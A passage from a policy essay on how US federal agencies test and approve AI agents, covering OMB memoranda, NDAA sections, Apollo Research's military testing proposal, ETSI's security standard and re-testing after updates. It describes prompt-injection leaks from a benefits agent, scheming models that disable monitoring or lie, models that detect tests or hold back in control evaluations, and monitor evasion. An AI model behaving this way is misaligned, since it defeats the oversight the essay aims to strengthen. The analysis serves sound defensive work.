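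The official who authorises the system then weighs the clean result on known attacks, the estimate of four leaks a year, the check on permissions and the accuracy on clean documents. She can't decide from the score alone, because an agent that narrowly fails but can open only one file at a time may be much safer than one that passes with access to the whole database. She could also approve the agent for payslips but delay approval for medical letters until the office has more experience.

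Finally, the contract lists what forces a new test:

| What changes | What the tester repeats |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces or retrains the model | All the attacks, and the accuracy check on clean documents |
| The office gives the agent a new tool or wider access | Attacks that use the new access, and the check on permissions |
| Claimants may send a new format, such as photographs | New attacks hidden in that format |
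| Someone hijacks the same product elsewhere | That attack and several variations on it |
| Six months pass with no other change | Attacks published since the last test |

### The budget office's rules and USAi

The Office of Management and Budget sets the binding rules for federal civilian offices. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, defines a use of AI as "high-impact" if the AI's output is the main basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, and it presumes that deciding benefit claims qualifies. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who oversee it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. They must stop any high-impact use that lacks them, unless the agency's chief AI officer signs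 a waiver.

That is a real consequence, and it rightly applies to the use of a model. But M-25-21 sets no pass mark, so the benefits office could run 50 trials or 5,000 and claim to have complied either way. M-25-21 also lets an agency that can't examine the model send its test data to the vendor and get the results back, which shows the vendor the questions. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't cover many real benefits offices, because US states run unemployment insurance and food assistance.

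A companion memorandum on purchases, M-25-22, calls for contract terms that let an agency keep testing a product in service and require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features. These terms give the office a contractual basis for its list of triggers, which still has to be written.

A later addition shows that a requirement can enter contracts without a way to measure compliance. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* reports that a presidential order told agencies to buy only AI that is "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", and that it was uncertain how the major AI companies would apply this. In December 2025, the budget office's memorandum M-26-04 turned the order into contract terms. The memorandum relies mostly on documents from the vendor, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses. Without a test score, two agencies could read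 the same documents and disagree about whether a model is neutral.

Better methods may come from an agreement that CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA) signed on 18 March 2026, which covers USAi, the shared platform where agencies try out models. CAISI helps design tests of performance, security and functionality in federal staff's actual work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The two bodies also planned guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA promised checklists that other agencies could use for their own missions, and expected the work to reduce duplicated effort.

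This should help agencies with the steps they find hardest, which are turning a worry into a claim and choosing a measure for it. Checking models after deployment is probably the most valuable part, since a model's score before purchase may not predict how it performs in service. But the agreement doesn't require anyone to do anything. An agency can ignore a poor result on USAi, and the announcements set no threshold. A test on the shared platform also can't cover a benefits agent's access to the case database, because that access exists only in the benefits office.

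The civilian rules set a consequence but no numerical threshold for applying it. USAi may supply numbers, but they would carry no consequence. The simplest fix would be for the budget office to require agencies to publish the claim, the measure and the threshold for each high-impact use. The budget office wouldn't have to choose the thresholds itself, and an agency office that had settled for 50 trials would have to defend that choice in public.

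### Section 1533 and the intelligence agencies' standards

The budget office's memoranda don't apply to national security systems. For military AI, Congress used Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 to set up a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, which will write one assessment framework for the AI models the department uses. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) calls for performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, documentation of how developers built the models, and time periods for validating them. The team must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of the final use.

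The framework is due by 1 June 2027. The department must assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028 and brief Congress within 30 days of each milestone. A major system has at least 500 users a year in the department, supports military operations or the department's own functions, and connects to an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious damage. The definition excludes systems still in research and testing.

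Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, point out in *The NDAA* that Congress set no performance thresholds and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They partly accept the lack of thresholds, because a number in a statute soon goes out of date and is hard to change. They are more worried about the 500-user cutoff, because some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential jobs, may have only a few users.

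The 500-user threshold also works poorly for agents. GenAI.mil has well over 500 users, but most of the department's 100,000 agents surely have far fewer each. The department could assess the platform carefully and never look at an agent that one logistics office has connected to its fuel orders. A threshold based on the number of people and systems an agent can affect would be better.

A separate provision, section 6603, covers publicly available models, such as ChatGPT, that intelligence agencies host on classified systems. The agencies' chief AI officer must set testing standards for common uses, which WilmerHale lists as machine translation, object detection and object recognition. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) gives the qualities to evaluate: "performance, efficacy, safety, fairness,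 transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness".

Some of the qualities on that list are easier to test than others. A tester can measure the performance of a translation tool by comparing its output with the work of skilled human translators, and an agency could set a limit on serious errors now. There is no such test for "appropriateness". I expect the useful standards to cover translation and object recognition first, because people can agree on the right answer, and the remaining qualities to end up as questions on a form. A neighbouring provision, section 6602, directs the heads of intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI they buy or build, but WilmerHale found little guidance in it on how to do so.

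### The 30-day target in the fiscal 2027 bill

While the Pentagon's team works on its framework, the House has been pushing for faster deployment. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, from May 2026, includes a "rapid deployment framework" meant to get AI systems onto the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release.

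The provision calls for security reviews, adversarial testing, supply chain checks and continuous monitoring. It would have the department reuse authorisation documents to save time, and keep a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status. The department would still have to comply with every existing testing requirement.

The provision would require officials to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system, and to tell Congress each year how close they were to 30 days. Its weakness is that they would not have to report how often deployed systems made serious mistakes or were successfully attacked, so they would focus on speed. The provision also lists several earlier laws that the fast process must fit with, including section 1513 on contractor security, but it doesn't name section 1533. The general duty to comply with testing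 rules should cover the gap, though naming section 1533 would be safer.

None of this was law by early December. The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate's committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 8 December a new House text combined the defence bill with several others (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The May wording therefore indicates what the House committee wanted, but may differ from whatever becomes law.

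Some senators want tighter oversight of military AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would forbid high-consequence uses, such as support for lethal targeting, until a very senior official had approved them in writing. Approval would depend on realistic tests, including tests against an adversary where feasible, as well as fallback plans, logs and monitoring. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reports that in October a bipartisan group proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors whose models the Pentagon already uses.

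### Apollo Research's proposal for military testing

In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo Research summarises its proposal for adding the missing thresholds. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would add two kinds of AI evaluation to the tests they already run on new equipment. They would write the acceptable failure rates into the test plan beforehand, then compare the results with those rates when deciding whether to buy or deploy.

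A scheming evaluation tests whether a model secretly works against its operators. Typically, testers give the model a task and plant evidence that its overseers will block or replace it. They then check whether it disables the monitoring or lies about what it did. A control evaluation tests the safeguards around the model. Testers have a model try to cause harm and count how often the monitors and permissions fail to stop it.

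Suppose an agent orders fuel for an air base, and the harm being assessed is that it secretly changes orders to serve an aim its operators didn't give it. If it never does this in 300 independent scenarios, the upper bound on how often it does so is about 1%. If the monitor misses 5% of deliberate attempts, multiplying the two rates gives at most about one undetected sabotage in 2,000 tasks. The agency could compare that figure with the rate in its plan.

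However, the multiplication depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the agent would misbehave as often in service as in the test, but some models now suspect a test in nearly every case. The second is that the agent picks its moments at random, but a scheming model would wait until the monitor was weak. The control evaluation is the more reliable half of the proposal because the testers order the model to attack instead of hoping that it reveals itself. Even so, a model might hold back from attacking as well as it could.

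Setting the acceptable failure rate before the test is a good idea however likely scheming is, because it stops an official who wants the system from seeing a 3% failure rate and then deciding that 3% is acceptable. Using the existing test process is also sensible, because military programmes already have test plans, test ranges and officials who can stop a purchase. Apollo also suggests realistic honeypots for defence settings, which are false opportunities to misbehave, such as an administrator password that appears to have been forgotten. An agency could leave some in place after deployment to continue the test.

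Apollo would profit from such testing, and it can't say what rate of sabotage a commander should accept. A rate of 1% might be acceptable for an agent that drafts travel forms. I doubt testers could demonstrate a low enough rate today for an agent that recommends targets, so the agency should limit what that agent can do instead.

### A European baseline without a pass mark

The European standards body ETSI offers a different route, based on a voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and then, around the end of that year, into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard sets out 13 security principles that cover an AI system from design to retirement. It covers only security, so it does not address errors such as a chatbot misreading a benefits rule.

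The standard assigns duties to particular parties, whereas the American rules mostly leave this to each contract. The developer has to test the model before release. The organisation that runs the system also has to test it before use, with the developer's help, and the developer should share its own findings. Under the British code, developers should treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests, and should help customers prepare for it, for example by letting them try it early.

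A benefits office could therefore cite one document and get most of its testing process, including a trigger for re-testing. It would still have to choose the 1% limit on successful attacks itself, because the standard doesn't set one. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Leaving the limit to the office is probably right for now, because a suitable limit depends on what each agent can access, while the rules for who tests and when can stay the same for years.

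### When the vendor changes the model

Updates are a problem for all of these routes. One view is that every update should trigger a full test, because outsiders can't tell a harmless update from a dangerous one. Vendors can answer that most updates are small and that waiting for a test delays security fixes.

The vendors are partly right, because repeating a small, strict test is expensive and not very safe. Suppose the benefits office re-tests after monthly updates and allows no successes in 300 trials. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would have about a 97% chance of failing at least one test in the year, so the office would keep suspending a good product. If every version had a true rate of 1%, there would still be about a 45% chance that at least one of the 12 would pass.

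A better approach is to run the same attacks on the old and new versions and look at where the results differ. If three attacks succeed against the new version but failed against the old one, the office can investigate those attacks and order the full test. It should add some new attacks each time, because the vendor may have trained the model on the earlier ones. The office can then start using the new version on a small share of documents, while keeping the old one available in case it has to switch back.

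This works only if the vendor keeps the old version available and announces the change. FedRAMP doesn't always require advance notice, so the contract should require it. The registry in the House bill would help the Pentagon because officials can't re-test a change they don't know about. The bill also calls for rules on fielding a system quickly after material changes to its software, model, data or setting, but only for weapons and for AI that influences the use of force.

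Incidents should trigger tests too, even if the model has not changed. Gillibrand's bill has a useful list of such incidents, including stolen model weights, poisoned data, altered safety filters, a newly discovered backdoor, and deceptive behaviour that the contractor had not disclosed. A model that was safe to use may no longer be safe once an attacker has a copy to practise attacks on.

### Relying on another agency's test

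If 50 agencies want the same model, 50 full evaluations would waste the time of scarce specialists and give the vendor 50 sets of questions to answer. Section 1533 addresses this by requiring the Pentagon's framework to include procedures for using assessments by other executive agencies to meet its own requirements. A CAISI assessment could count. The clause doesn't mention private evaluators or allied governments, though the Pentagon's team could add them.

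The objection to relying on another agency's approval is that two agencies may use the same model in different systems. A test of a State Department chatbot shows little about an AI agent that handles benefits and has access to a database and an email account. An official may also rely on another agency's approval because it protects her from blame.

Both sides are partly right, and the testing can be divided. One agency can test the model for everyone, covering known attacks, dangerous skills and basic accuracy, while each user tests its own instructions, files, tools and permissions. The intelligence agencies have the best case for relying more on the shared results, because section 6602 promotes sharing the systems with "the greatest potential for re-use without significant modification" (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). If a shared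 system is unmodified, most of the earlier test result still applies.

A successful attack is better evidence than a failed one, so an agency could reasonably rely on someone else's test to reject a product but not to approve one.

Classified tests are harder to reuse. Suppose the NSA tells the benefits office that a model passed a test but can't describe the test. The official is supposed to accept the remaining risk without knowing what it is. She can't tell whether the NSA tested the model against instructions hidden in documents, or whether the tested agent had the same permissions as hers. But the NSA may know of a real attack that no public tester has seen, and it would be foolish to ignore a warning because the details are secret.

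Intelligence agencies already share parts of secret reports by writing a version that leaves out sources and methods, so that people with a lower clearance, or none, can read it. A similar summary of an AI test could give the model version, the date, the type of set-up, the broad classes of attack and the changes that would void the result. A few cleared staff in each large department could read the rest and advise the official. If the NSA can't release even this summary, the civilian office should still stop if the result is bad, but it should not count a good result as evidence.

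### Testing under orders to hurry

Agencies also have to do all this while under orders to adopt AI quickly. NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update procurement so that they can get the most advanced models quickly. Section 1521 of the 2026 act sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud services. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for accepting that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and creates a "Barrier Removal Board". Kraus concludes that the section 1533 framework may turn out to be less focused on safety than its wording suggests.

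Approving AI tools quickly can also improve security. Staff who can't get a good tool at work may paste documents into an unapproved one at home. Newer models often resist attacks better than the ones they replace, so a slow approval can leave an agency with the more vulnerable model.

The argument for waiting is that some new versions are worse in ways nobody notices at first. The benefits office can make a rough comparison of the risks. Its current agent follows 1% of hidden instructions, and it expects the new model to follow 0.4%. If 100 documents containing such instructions arrive in three months, waiting that long leads to 0.6 more leaks on average than switching at once. If the new model instead followed 5%, switching at once would lead to four more leaks than waiting. The office should therefore test first if it thinks the chance of such a bad version is above about 13%. This threshold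 is the same for any length of delay, because a longer wait increases both leak figures in the same proportion.

The numbers are invented, and a real office would also count the hours a better agent saves, but they illustrate the disagreement. People who want speed think bad versions are rare or easy to reverse, while people who want tests think they are common or do lasting harm. Agencies could find out by recording how often an update makes things worse.

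Much of the delay is also avoidable. Running 300 automated trials may take a day or less. Agreeing on the harm and the claim, writing the attacks and getting access to the model take longer, but an agency can do nearly all of that work before the next model exists. Basumallik and colleagues complain that section 1533 allows a year and a half for the framework while developers release new frontier models many times a year. A framework that specified the tests and let others update the attacks could remain usable as new models come out.

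On that basis, 30 days is a reasonable target for a chatbot with no access to sensitive systems, but it is too short for skilled people to attack an agent properly, study what they find and try again. The Pentagon could put the new model on its platform within the month with few permissions, and widen them as the test results came in. The House bill would also set up a register of test facilities, including private and university ones. The December text still includes the register, which should ease the shortage a little.

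### Evidence that requirements improve outcomes

Agencies need more than good test scores to show that a requirement works. They need to know whether offices with a test-based requirement have fewer leaks, wrong decisions and successful appeals than offices without one, and how much longer the requirement makes people wait for their money.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could recruit 40 benefits offices that plan to use the same kind of agent and randomly choose 20 that must meet the requirement before they start. The other 20 would follow current practice for a year. Researchers would then send each office 200 documents with harmless hidden instructions, such as one to email a made-up record to an address the researchers control. That would give 4,000 trials in each group, enough to distinguish a 1% success rate from a 2% rate quite reliably if the trials are independent.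 The real precision would be lower because all the agents may share a weakness.

Counting reported incidents alone would be misleading, because offices that test carefully also tend to watch more closely for leaks, so they may report more because they notice more. The House bill would create an incident-reporting programme for the Pentagon's AI, and its early figures will have the same problem. Using planted documents avoids this problem because researchers know how many they sent.

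Section 1533 could provide a second comparison at almost no extra cost. From 2028 the Pentagon must have assessed systems with 500 or more users, but not similar systems with slightly fewer. If the assessments help, systems just above the threshold should suffer fewer successful test attacks and serious errors than systems just below it. Researchers would have to check that nobody was keeping a system at 499 users to avoid assessment. If they found no difference, the Pentagon should change the tests or spend the money on tighter permissions.
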